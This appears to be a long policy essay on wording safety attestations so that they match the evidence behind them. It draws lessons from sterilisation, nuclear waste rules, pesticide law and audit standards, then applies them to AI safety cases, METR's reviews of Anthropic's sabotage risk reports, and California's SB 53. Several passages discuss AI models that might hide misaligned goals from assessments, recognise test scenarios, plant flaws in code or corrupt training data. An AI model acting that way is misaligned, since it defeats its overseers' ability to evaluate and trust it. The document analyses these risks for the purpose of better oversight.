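Strictly, an item is sterile only if nothing on it is alive. *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter from USP, the organisation that sets American quality standards for medicines, says that testing is currently too limited to apply that definition to a whole batch. Manufacturers instead work to a *sterility assurance level*, officially defined as the probability of a single living microbe on an item after sterilisation (*Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*). The usual level for an injected drug is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

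The formula for clean tests requires 3 million items without a live microbe to demonstrate that level at 95% confidence, and the test destroys every item. A sterility test usually uses about 20 containers from a batch. If one container in 100 is contaminated, all 20 will pass 82% of the time. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* points out that some microbes may not grow under the test conditions, so even a clean result for the entire batch would not guarantee sterility.

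Laboratories can, however, measure how fast microbes die. They put, say, a million tough bacterial spores on a strip, expose it to steam or gas for a set time and count the survivors, then repeat this with longer exposures. On a logarithmic scale the counts tend to fall along a straight line:

log₁₀ N(t) = log₁₀ N₀ − t/D.

Here N₀ is the starting number, N(t) is the number alive after time *t*, and D is the time needed to kill 90% of those still alive. *Using nitric oxide (NO) for gas sterilization at room temperature* used this method, then extended the line. Going from 10⁶ spores to 10⁻⁶ takes (6 − (−6)) × D, or 12 D. If D is two minutes, the cycle lasts 24 minutes.

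| Exposure | Expected survivors per item | What it would take to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 D | 1,000 | Counting survivors on a few items |
| 6 D | 1 | Counting survivors on a few dozen items |
| 8 D | 0.01 | Treating several hundred items and seeing how many grow anything |
| 12 D | 0.000001 | About 3 million items with no growth |

A laboratory can test as far as the third row with some effort. The last four tenfold reductions depend on the line staying straight, which assumes that every spore has the same chance of dying in the next minute, however long it has survived.

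Suppose instead that 100 of the million spores are tougher, and their number takes twice as long to fall tenfold. After 6 D the laboratory should expect 1.1 survivors instead of the 1 predicted by the straight line, a difference it would be very unlikely to notice. After 12 D the chance of a survivor is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the target.

The nitric oxide study followed an international standard that accepts the line if its R², a measure of how closely the points follow it, is at least 0.8 (1 is a perfect fit). This is a loose check. Survivor counts of 1,000,000, 31,600, 2,000, 250, 63, 25 and 16 at equal intervals pass with an R² of about 0.92, although the spores have almost stopped dying by the end. A second standard gives guidance on judging such departures from the line, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on R² alone.

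Manufacturers get most of their protection from a wide margin. To develop a steam cycle, they commonly use at least a million spores of an unusually heat-resistant species, with a D (the time needed to kill 90% of them) of more than 1.5 minutes. Going from a million spores to a one-in-a-million chance of a survivor takes twelve tenfold reductions, or at least 18 minutes. If a real product carries 100 microbes with a D of half a minute, 18 minutes gives 36 tenfold reductions. The resulting 10⁻³⁴ chance of a survivor is not a credible estimate, but the true survival curve could depart far from a straight line and the chance would still be below one in a million.

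The standard extrapolation for radiation is a curve, with each tenfold reduction in the chance of a surviving microbe needing a larger dose than the last. *Determination of the Sterilization Dose of Gamma-Ray Irradiation for Polyvinyl Alcohol-Collagen-Chitosan Composite*, a study of a membrane for gum surgery, reproduces part of the official table. An item with seven microbes on average needs 4.8 kilograys (the unit of dose) to reach a chance of 10⁻², then another 2.7, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 for the next four tenfold reductions. The doses increase because the table assumes that microbes vary in resistance, and those that survive longest tend to be the most resistant.

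In the most common version of this method, the manufacturer irradiates 100 items at the low dose and accepts the result if microbes grow on no more than two. By itself, two failures in 100 would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The step from 6% to one in a million comes entirely from the table.

Once a manufacturer has good reason to trust the curve, testing 20 containers adds very little. Regulators may then permit *parametric release*, in which the manufacturer releases a batch without a sterility test because the steriliser's records show the right temperature, pressure and time. Under the *Guidance on Parametric Release* from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, a manufacturer may drop the test only after showing that its whole system for assuring sterility is "fully robust and capable". When it revalidates a combination of equipment,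 cycle and load, for example after a change, it has to meet the same criteria as the first time. In the United States, parametric release also needs prior approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to USP's *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*.

A British accident shows why the steriliser's records can be better evidence than the samples. In 1972 several patients died at a hospital in Devonport after receiving contaminated glucose drips. Trapped air had kept the lowest bottles in the steriliser from getting hot enough. A thermometer had recorded the low temperature, but staff assumed it was faulty. The sample bottles then passed their sterility test.

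Heat and radiation would ruin some drugs, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately, then fill the containers in a very clean room. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* notes that the official definition excludes this method because it covers only what happens after a sterilising step. There is no survivor curve for contamination during filling, such as when a technician's sleeve brushes against a vial.

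### Nuclear waste

Sterilisation experiments take minutes or hours, but the American rules for burying long-lived nuclear waste cover 10,000 years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued these rules, Part 191 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 1985 and later revised them. Over the 10,000 years, a repository must have less than a one-in-10 chance of releasing more than a set amount of radioactivity, and less than a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing more than ten times that amount.

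We can calculate from plutonium-239's half-life of about 24,100 years that three quarters of it will remain after the 10,000 years. How much of it will escape is harder to predict, because that depends on water, rock and any drilling into the site, and nobody has observed a repository for 10,000 years.

EPA admitted this in the rule itself. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposal standards*, proof of how a repository will perform is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The operator must instead establish "a reasonable expectation" of compliance, based on the record before the deciding agency.

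This changed what counts as enough evidence but left the limits on radioactivity alone. The new phrase, "reasonable expectation", may barely have lowered the standard of proof. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2004), a case about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada complained that the phrase was vaguer than "reasonable assurance", the usual standard in nuclear licensing. Lawyers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that the two were identical, which satisfied Nevada. The new phrase did make the rule more transparent, because anyone who reads a certificate issued under it can find out what kind of proof is missing.

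EPA also chose probabilities that allow for some doubt about the model. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance that the whole model of a repository is badly wrong. That adds at most five percentage points to the risk, which could still meet a limit of one in 10. But it could easily exceed a limit of one in 1,000 by itself, and with a limit of one in a million, the model's results would hardly matter.

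### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

EPA has applied the standard to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, where the Department of Energy (DOE) buries clothing, tools, sludge and other waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The waste lies 655 metres down in an ancient bed of salt, which should creep around it and seal it in. DOE applied for certification in October 1996. EPA asked for more information, held public hearings and certified the site in May 1998.

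The certificate was conditional. As EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022) describes, DOE had to seal filled areas in a way EPA approved. Sites that send waste had to run quality assurance programmes and get EPA to approve how they check the waste's contents. Before WIPP closes, DOE must submit a plan for markers to warn later generations. Congress also required DOE to show every five years that the site still complied.

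In February 2014 a truck caught fire underground at WIPP, and nine days later a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst and released radioactive material. The laboratory had packed nitrate waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with it. DOE stopped burying waste at WIPP for nearly three years and abandoned one planned disposal area, Panel 9, over safety concerns.

WIPP's certificate covers the 10,000 years after disposal, not whether the facility is safe to run. The accidents therefore did not refute it, but they showed how narrow it was. They also raised doubts about part of its basis, since two of the four conditions concern how well the sites know and handle their own waste.

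EPA (2017) recertified the site and stated that the decision was not linked to the restart of disposal. For the 2022 decision, EPA considered the abandoned area and ran its own studies with different assumptions about how the salt closes empty rooms, how often future drillers plug their boreholes and how easily plutonium and similar elements dissolve. It concluded that WIPP still complied. In both decisions, EPA identified parts of DOE's analysis that needed improvement before the next application.

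A certificate that DOE has to renew is better than one that lasts forever, but the renewals are slower than "every five years" suggests. According to the dates in EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, the first two reviews each took less than two years, and the next two each took more than three. The May 2022 decision left DOE only 22 months before its next application was due in March 2024. DOE (2023) argued that this made it very hard to bring new data into the model, and EPA (2023) agreed to move the deadline to November 2026.

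Recertification also gets less outside scrutiny than the original certificate. EPA noted in 2006 that the law exempts it from rulemaking and judicial review. Recertification doesn't approve changes to the site, which EPA handles separately and which can be large. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in August 2026 DOE extended WIPP's working life to about 2083, with seven new disposal panels.

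A three-year review would be too slow for frontier models. DOE's duty to report any significant change in the site or its activities without waiting for the next application would transfer better. EPA can modify, suspend or revoke the certificate in response.

### Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain was supposed to hold up to 70,000 metric tons of waste, mostly spent fuel from power reactors. In 1992 Congress told EPA to write safety standards for it that were "based upon and consistent with" the recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences.

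The Academy reported in 1995 that there was no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It judged that most of the site's physical and geological behaviour could be assessed over about a million years. The greatest risk to people might not come until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and the Academy recommended judging compliance at the time of greatest risk. It repeated an earlier criticism that the 10,000-year limit "makes compliance rather easy".

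EPA chose 10,000 years, acknowledging that this departed from the Academy's advice. It argued that models could produce projections for later periods, but that these would not be reliable enough to base a decision on, and that other programmes also used 10,000 years. EPA required DOE to calculate and publish the later doses but set no limit on them.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the time limit in 2004 because Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy's advice and EPA had rejected it. The court did not decide whether EPA was right about the models. EPA could either write a standard consistent with the Academy's findings or ask Congress for permission to depart from them. The judges added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the period of greatest risk and then adjusted it for policy reasons.

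EPA's replacement rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a looser limit of 100 millirem a year for the period up to a million years. (Americans get roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The NRC adopted matching rules in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009). Nobody has found out whether DOE could have met them. According to an NRC court brief, DOE moved to withdraw its licence application in March 2010. The licensing board refused, but the project stalled and the repository has not been built.

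EPA also set assumptions by rule for whatever nobody could predict, and the court left this alone. The Academy thought that people could extrapolate human activity for a few hundred years at most. EPA told DOE to vary the geology, water and climate but to assume that society, technology and human biology never change. DOE had to calculate the dose to one hypothetical person with a set diet and water supply, living about 18 kilometres south of the waste.

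The result is a claim about what happens if people go on living roughly as they do now. If someone repeats it without that condition, it could be mistaken for a prediction for the year 12,000, which it is not.

### Food additives

In the 1950s, scientists told Congress that they had no way to determine a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, as the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts. Congress therefore passed the Delaney clause in 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Officials then only had to establish whether an additive caused cancer, which an appropriate laboratory test could show, and not how much of it was safe.

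The ban looked strict but workable when chemists could detect only fairly large traces of carcinogens. As their instruments improved from parts per million to parts per billion and beyond, they found carcinogens in food that had once passed as free of them, and the ban started to cover risks too small for anyone to measure.

Congress made one exception in 1962, allowing farmers to give animals a cancer-causing drug if methods approved by the FDA found no residue in the food. The FDA could therefore decide how sensitive the methods had to be. It eventually chose a sensitivity that would detect any residue with a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. For these drugs, "no residue" came to mean a risk below that level, which the wording of the law allowed.

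The FDA then tried a similar reading for colour additives, where the law had no such wording. It approved two dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at about one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court rejected this reading in 1987, even for the dye with the lower estimated risk.

In 1988, EPA, which regulates pesticides, announced much the same reading for pesticide residues in processed food. EPA defined a negligible risk as no more than a one-in-a-million chance of cancer from 70 years of exposure, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). If all 250 million Americans of the time had faced that maximum risk from one pesticide, it would have caused about 250 cancers over a lifetime, or three or four a year. The true number was probably lower because EPA's method was conservative, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, explained in 1994.

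EPA had a sensible reason for wanting the change. The law allowed cancer-causing pesticides on raw food, within limits. The Delaney clause applied only if processing concentrated the residue above the limit for the raw crop, as can happen when grapes are dried into raisins. The clause could therefore ban a pesticide with a tiny risk and permit a more dangerous one whose residue stayed within the limit.

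The Ninth Circuit rejected EPA's reading in 1992. It found the clause "clear and mandatory" and noted that officials had enforced it literally for 30 years. The judges knew that many experts considered the rule unwise, but they thought EPA was asking them to approve a more enlightened system than the one Congress had set up. They wrote that any change was "for Congress to direct."

EPA had published its new interpretation and its reasons and had taken comments from the public, but it had no authority to make the change.

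The Supreme Court left the decision in place in 1993. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had just left as head of EPA, had warned that growers might replace them with more harmful ones. The economist Craig Osteen similarly argued in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that a rule based on only one risk, and that forbids any comparison with the alternatives, can raise other risks to health and the environment. The effects could also spread to raw crops, because EPA's policy was generally to ban a pesticide from a crop if it couldn't approve the residue in food made from that crop.

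By then, Congress and the Clinton administration were openly debating whether to replace the zero-risk standard with "negligible risk", according to *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993) by ACUS, which advises federal agencies on procedure. In 1996 Congress unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them.

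For cancer, this was a weaker rule than zero and close to what EPA had wanted in 1988. In return, Congress added protections that EPA could not have created by reinterpreting one sentence of the old law. The new standard covers both raw and processed food, which ended the odd difference in how the law treated them. EPA has to add up a person's exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home, and it normally has to apply an extra tenfold margin to protect infants and children. Congress also gave EPA ten years to recheck every existing limit.

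Reinterpretation kept useful pesticides on the market for a few years, and the defeat in court probably helped push Congress to act. But Congress took nine years after the Academy's 1987 report on the problem to pass the new Act, which changed the rule only for pesticides. The Delaney clause still applies to ordinary food additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

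### Evidence and authority

| Step | Grounds for it | Who approved it | Treatment of the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending survivor curves for sterile products | Measured death rates and a wide margin | Standards bodies and medicines regulators | The sterility level is itself a probability |
| "Reasonable expectation" for WIPP | Site studies, models and repeated review | EPA, with authority from Congress | EPA stated it in the rule |
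| The 10,000-year limit for Yucca Mountain | EPA's distrust of longer projections | EPA, against the advice Congress had told it to follow | DOE had to publish later doses, with no limit on them |
| "Negligible risk" for pesticides, 1988 | Estimates from animal tests | EPA, against the statute | EPA published its reasoning |
| "Reasonable certainty" for pesticides, 1996 | The same kind of estimates | Congress | Congress wrote it into the standard |

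Regulators disclosed the uncertainty in every row of the table, and courts still rejected two of the five steps. Disclosure let critics see what had happened, but it didn't give an agency powers it lacked. In 1996, Congress knew little more about the risk from pesticides than EPA had known in 1988, but it had the authority to decide how much of that risk people should accept.

A developer has the authority to rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2026. An auditor would not have that authority over a threshold set by law. Suppose a statute required a "negligible" risk of catastrophe and an auditor decided that one in a million was close enough. A court could throw out the certificate because nobody had authorized the auditor to decide how much risk the public should bear, even if the figure were reasonable and the auditor had published it.

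### AI claims with and without a measured law

Some claims about AI do have something like a survivor curve. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts on average, then by the formula for clean tests, someone who asks 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The extrapolation is sound as long as the model, the request and the settings stay the same and each attempt starts afresh.

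One part of security against theft, the time needed to copy a model's weights, also follows a simple law. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the network lets out no more than 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes at least 23 days. An auditor can measure the file's size and check the speed limit. The calculation doesn't cover a thief who finds another way out or compresses the file.

Forecasts of rare failures across many different prompts are less reliable, because real use may include a kind of prompt that the test lacked. The 100 tough spores pose much the same problem. Microbiologists have had decades to learn which spores are toughest, and they deliberately test with those, but nobody yet knows which prompts are most likely to make a language model fail.

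Other claims have no law to extend, including the claims that nobody will invent a new kind of jailbreak, that a model lacks a skill its testers failed to elicit, that it behaves well when it believes nobody is watching, and that a state could not steal it. If each round of safety training cut successful attacks tenfold, including attacks the developer had never seen, the developer could count rounds as a manufacturer counts minutes in a steriliser. No one has established such a rule, and it would be unlikely to hold for long, because attackers can learn from one another's successes and change their methods. The closest comparison in medicine is a drug filled in a clean room, whose maker can control every step and inspect every filter but cannot certify a sterility assurance level.

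## Wording an attestation so that it matches its evidence

An auditor can't check every entry in a large company's books, so accountants have standard ways of telling readers how much work they did and how sure they are. Their international standards separate three kinds of job.

In an audit of annual accounts, the auditor gives *reasonable assurance*. The auditor studies the company's financial controls, tests samples of transactions, asks banks to confirm balances and watches staff count the inventory. The auditor words the opinion positively, stating that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. An error is material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts.

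In a review, the accountant gives only *limited assurance*. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together, and does more work if something looks wrong. The accountant then words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

The third kind, *agreed-upon procedures*, gives no assurance. The accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the results, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. For example, the accountant might report that 48 of 50 invoices matched their delivery notes.

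Even reasonable assurance is not certainty. Auditors work from samples, accounts contain estimates (such as how many customers will never pay), and managers can forge documents. Auditors often think about the remaining risk as a product:

audit risk = chance of a material error × chance that the company's controls miss it × chance that the auditor misses it.

Suppose a company's accounts have a 40% chance of containing a material error, and the company's own controls have a 50% chance of missing it. If the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5%, the audit must miss no more than a quarter of the errors that get past those controls. An AI certifier who wanted to give reasonable assurance that a model's risk is negligible could not do this calculation, because nobody knows how often models have dangerous skills that their developers missed, or how often outside testers would miss them too.

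Limited assurance is easier to give, but its wording is easier to abuse because someone who hasn't looked at anything can truthfully say that nothing came to their attention. The standards therefore require enough work to make the conclusion meaningful, and the accountant has to summarise that work in the report. A developer's statement that it "found no evidence" of a dangerous capability also needs enough work behind it and a summary of that work.

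Auditors also have set wordings for accounts that they can't fully endorse.

| | The problem affects part of the accounts | The problem could affect the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor found a material error** | Qualified opinion: fair "except for" the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| **The auditor could not get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion: fair "except for" the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer: no opinion |

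An auditor hired too late to watch the stock count might give a qualified opinion. If a fire had destroyed most of the records, the auditor would disclaim an opinion. A disclaimer doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. Similarly, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean it found the model unsafe. A company can usually rebuild its records and be audited again, whereas the evidence missing for an unverifiable safety threshold may not exist anywhere.

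### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

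At the higher levels, auditors take even less for granted. Depending on the level, they might need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it and used its computing power, and how managers made safety decisions. The company might show secret material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Because a single visit is not enough for things that change quickly, the proposal combines periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as safety culture with reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and with automated monitoring of the rest.

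Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet. Only Level 4 rules out significant deception by the company, but a law that demanded it today would create another unattainable threshold, this time for auditors. It would also tempt them to overstate their work, because undiscovered deception looks the same as no deception.

Reaching Level 4 would not make every safety threshold verifiable. A company may tell its auditors everything it knows and still not know whether its model has a dangerous skill. The levels grade the audit, so auditors at Level 4 could be very confident in the company's honesty and still report that nobody can tell whether the risk is negligible.

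A law could instead require a level that auditors can deliver now and make each certificate state its level. But everyone might then settle for that level. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on the upper two levels, and they want the leading companies to run early trials of them. This work would give lawmakers a basis for raising the requirement later.

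### Listing the doubts

A certifier could try to state its confidence as a number instead of choosing a grade. Barrett and colleagues tried this on their seven-part fragment of a safety case, where 95% confidence overall required 99.3% in every part. They calculated this both by multiplying the confidence in each part (0.993⁷ is about 0.95) and by adding up the doubts (7 × 0.7% is about 5%). Adding works even when the parts depend on one another, because the chance that at least one part is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. For a case with 70 parts, adding allows only about 0.07% doubt in each part if overall confidence is to reach 95%.

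It is hard to see where such figures could come from. Some parts of the argument are predictions, such as whether a model would help attackers "in any realistic setting". Experts can estimate that probability, but their estimate will be subjective, and another panel might give a different one.

Barrett and colleagues experimented with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They used language models in place of the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may overlook the same things. The researchers present the method as worth further investigation, and found that trying to produce numerical estimates can improve a safety case even when the numbers are doubtful.

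They also recommend looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons why an argument might fail. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help hackers because it failed a set of hacking tests. One defeater is that the testers gave it poor tools. Another is that the tests left out an important kind of attack. The developer can answer the first by repeating the tests with better tools, and the second by adding the missing attack or narrowing the claim.

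Developers are bad at finding weaknesses in their own arguments, so Barrett and colleagues want challengers, including some from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws. The developer decides which doubts to tackle first by considering how much each one lowers confidence in the main claim, how badly it damages the logic, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

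In an attestation, a list of unresolved defeaters is often more useful than a figure such as "90% confident". A reader who knows that nobody tested the model with better tools can ask for that test. Such a list existed for the Nimrod, as open and unclassified hazards, but the people responsible for the safety case did not act on it.

### METR's reviews as specimens

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some of the best examples of an outsider agreeing with a safety claim without endorsing all the evidence for it. In the latest review, from November 2026, METR accepted that the risk was low but doubted that the models were still below the threshold for automated research.

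METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows the method in more detail. It covers Anthropic's case that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own measurements of the model and on outside research. The review took about three weeks.

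Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, such as the model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. METR agreed that five added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. It then graded Anthropic's four general claims, scoring the reasoning for each claim separately from how much METR agreed with it.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | METR's view |
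|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

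The second claim is a negative one, like an accountant's limited assurance, and METR could accept it fairly easily. It is reassuring only to the extent that the third claim holds, because failing to find such goals means little if the model could have hidden them. METR was uncertain about the third claim because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios, and because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and so might have missed something worse.

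METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR thought it was still possible to design tests that would establish such a limit for current models, whereas Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't establish one.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new feats. Those weeks of use are decent evidence that the model lacks spectacular abilities, but much weaker evidence against hidden goals, since a model that concealed its goals for that long would also have caused no major incidents.

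Without numbers, readers can't tell from the phrase "very low but not negligible" whether the risk has grown since earlier models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had used the same words for the less capable Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR made a related complaint about Opus 4.6, that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals.

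Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Financial auditors also get clients to correct their accounts before signing, but the public normally sees only the corrected version. METR (2026) instead published reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier review, which assesses the report as METR first received it and so shows how good Anthropic's argument was before METR helped to fix it.

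The reviews also state the limits of their conclusions. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the conclusion covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models and does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

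METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data. This arrangement looks closer to Level 2 than the earlier reviews did.

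### Rewriting "negligible"

Suppose a certifier receives a draft attestation containing the sentence "The risk of harmful assistance is negligible." An honest replacement might read as follows, with test results invented for this example.

> We tested Model K, version 4.2, through its public interface from 2 to 13 November 2026, with the standard instructions and the safety classifiers released on 1 November. We sent 60,000 ordinary requests for help with the dangerous tasks in Annex A, using 100 variants of each of 600 templates. Our grading program found no harmful answers. In a separate check, it caught 80% of answers that we knew to be harmful. If the model gave harmful answers to more than 0.07% of such requests, a test like this would have found at least one with a probability of about 95%. This assumes that the model did not behave better because it recognised the test, and that results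 within a template have a correlation of 0.1, which we estimated from an older model that sometimes failed. If variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the 0.07% limit rises to about 0.6%. Eight specialists also spent 400 hours trying to get past the safeguards and did not succeed, but we draw no failure rate from this. We did not test stolen or retrained copies, languages other than English, or attackers with more time or skill, and we give no opinion on whether the overall risk is negligible. This statement expires on 13 February 2027. It lapses earlier if the developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its classifiers, if anyone demonstrates a way past the safeguards, or if requests turn out to have reached the model without passing through the classifiers.

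The original sentence didn't show how little the tests could establish. If people send the model a million requests of this kind in a year, a rate of 0.07% means 700 harmful answers. That may be acceptable, but few people would call it negligible.

The 0.07% limit allows for the correlated prompts and the grader's mistakes. Treating all 60,000 requests as independent and the grader as perfect would have given 0.005%. Because the statement gives the number of templates, a regulator can also see that doubling that number would halve the limit, while doubling the variants of each template would barely change it.

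The replacement combines three of the accountants' forms. For ordinary requests, it gives a positive conclusion about a narrow claim. For the attacks, it reports only findings, as in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The last exclusion is a disclaimer.

Setting an expiry date takes judgement. Three months would be short for an aircraft part, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. Conditions can also concern events outside the audited company. METR, for instance, thought the case for Anthropic's near-future models should depend on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since Claude might have more opportunities for sabotage at such a developer than at Anthropic.

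Changes to the model are hard to track. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies build products on models that someone else maintains and may update without notice. Such a company could keep displaying a certificate for a model it no longer uses. To prevent this, the developer would have to report every change, and buyers would need somewhere to check whether a certificate is still valid. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases, which buyers could use for this check.

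If a certificate lapses automatically whenever someone gets past the safeguards, and the developer must then withdraw its product, the developer has a strong reason to conceal any such case. A safer rule would probably have the lapse trigger a prompt retest, treat withdrawal as a separate decision, and punish concealment more heavily than failure.

### Who gives the yes or no

Buyers and regulators might object that they can't use a certificate like this. A hospital choosing an AI system has nobody who can judge a correlation of 0.1, and a regulator must either allow a release or block it. Certifiers also have a selfish reason to hedge, because a statement with enough exclusions can never turn out to be false. If every certificate carries the same page of caveats, people will stop reading it.

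The usual reply is that the certifier should supply the evidence and the regulator should make the decision, just as an auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts without telling anyone whether to buy the shares. A regulator could publish a rule that turns a detailed certificate into a yes or no. The rule might allow a release for three months if the audit reached Level 2, the limit for ordinary requests was below 0.1%, and outside specialists had spent at least 300 hours attacking the safeguards without success. If Model K met all three conditions, the regulator would say yes, and the hospital could rely on that answer without reading the annexes.

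If the regulator said yes, it would be deciding that the public should accept the remaining risk for three months. It needs the authority to decide that, as EPA learned with pesticides. A certifier who writes "negligible" makes the same decision without any authority and presents it as a test result.

The certifier still chooses the templates, defines a harmful answer and estimates the correlation, and each of these choices affects the result. A regulator could set some of them in advance. To discourage empty hedging, it could also require certifiers to search for planted skills, as Sizewell B's inspectors had to search for planted defects, and to state how many they missed next to any clean result.

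Presentation also matters, because the people who decide may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them the level of confidence in pictures where possible. A chart showing the weak parts of the argument could help a minister or chief executive a good deal, but a single green light would have the same problem as "negligible".

The reply is convincing where a regulator has the power to refuse and staff who can understand the certificate. Without such a regulator, the developer receives the certificate and decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. If the developer publishes the certificate, careful wording would still let outsiders see how much risk it had chosen to take, but would not stop it from going ahead.

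## Who certifies frontier AI and what the law does about overstated claims

American laws on frontier AI so far mostly require a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They don't require anyone to certify that the risk is negligible. An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan, so this approach avoids one kind of unverifiable threshold. But readers may still take "complies with its safety framework" to mean "safe". A weak plan is also easier to comply with than a strong one.

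### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

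A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk, and for each new model the company must report how far outside evaluators were involved. Apparently, it could lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030 and a summary for the state's attorney general, but legislators removed this before the bill passed.

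SB 53 also bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Three invented statements show how much the exception matters.

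1. A developer writes that outside specialists attacked its model for two weeks, but they had only three days. If the company knew this, it did not make the statement in good faith.
2. A developer writes that its model is "well below" a threshold, while its internal estimates put the model just under the line. The estimates would be strong evidence that the statement was misleading.
3. A developer writes that the risk is negligible. Its tests came out clean and its managers sincerely believe the statement. The attorney general would have to argue that the belief was unreasonable, and the company could reply that other developers draw the same conclusion from similar tests.

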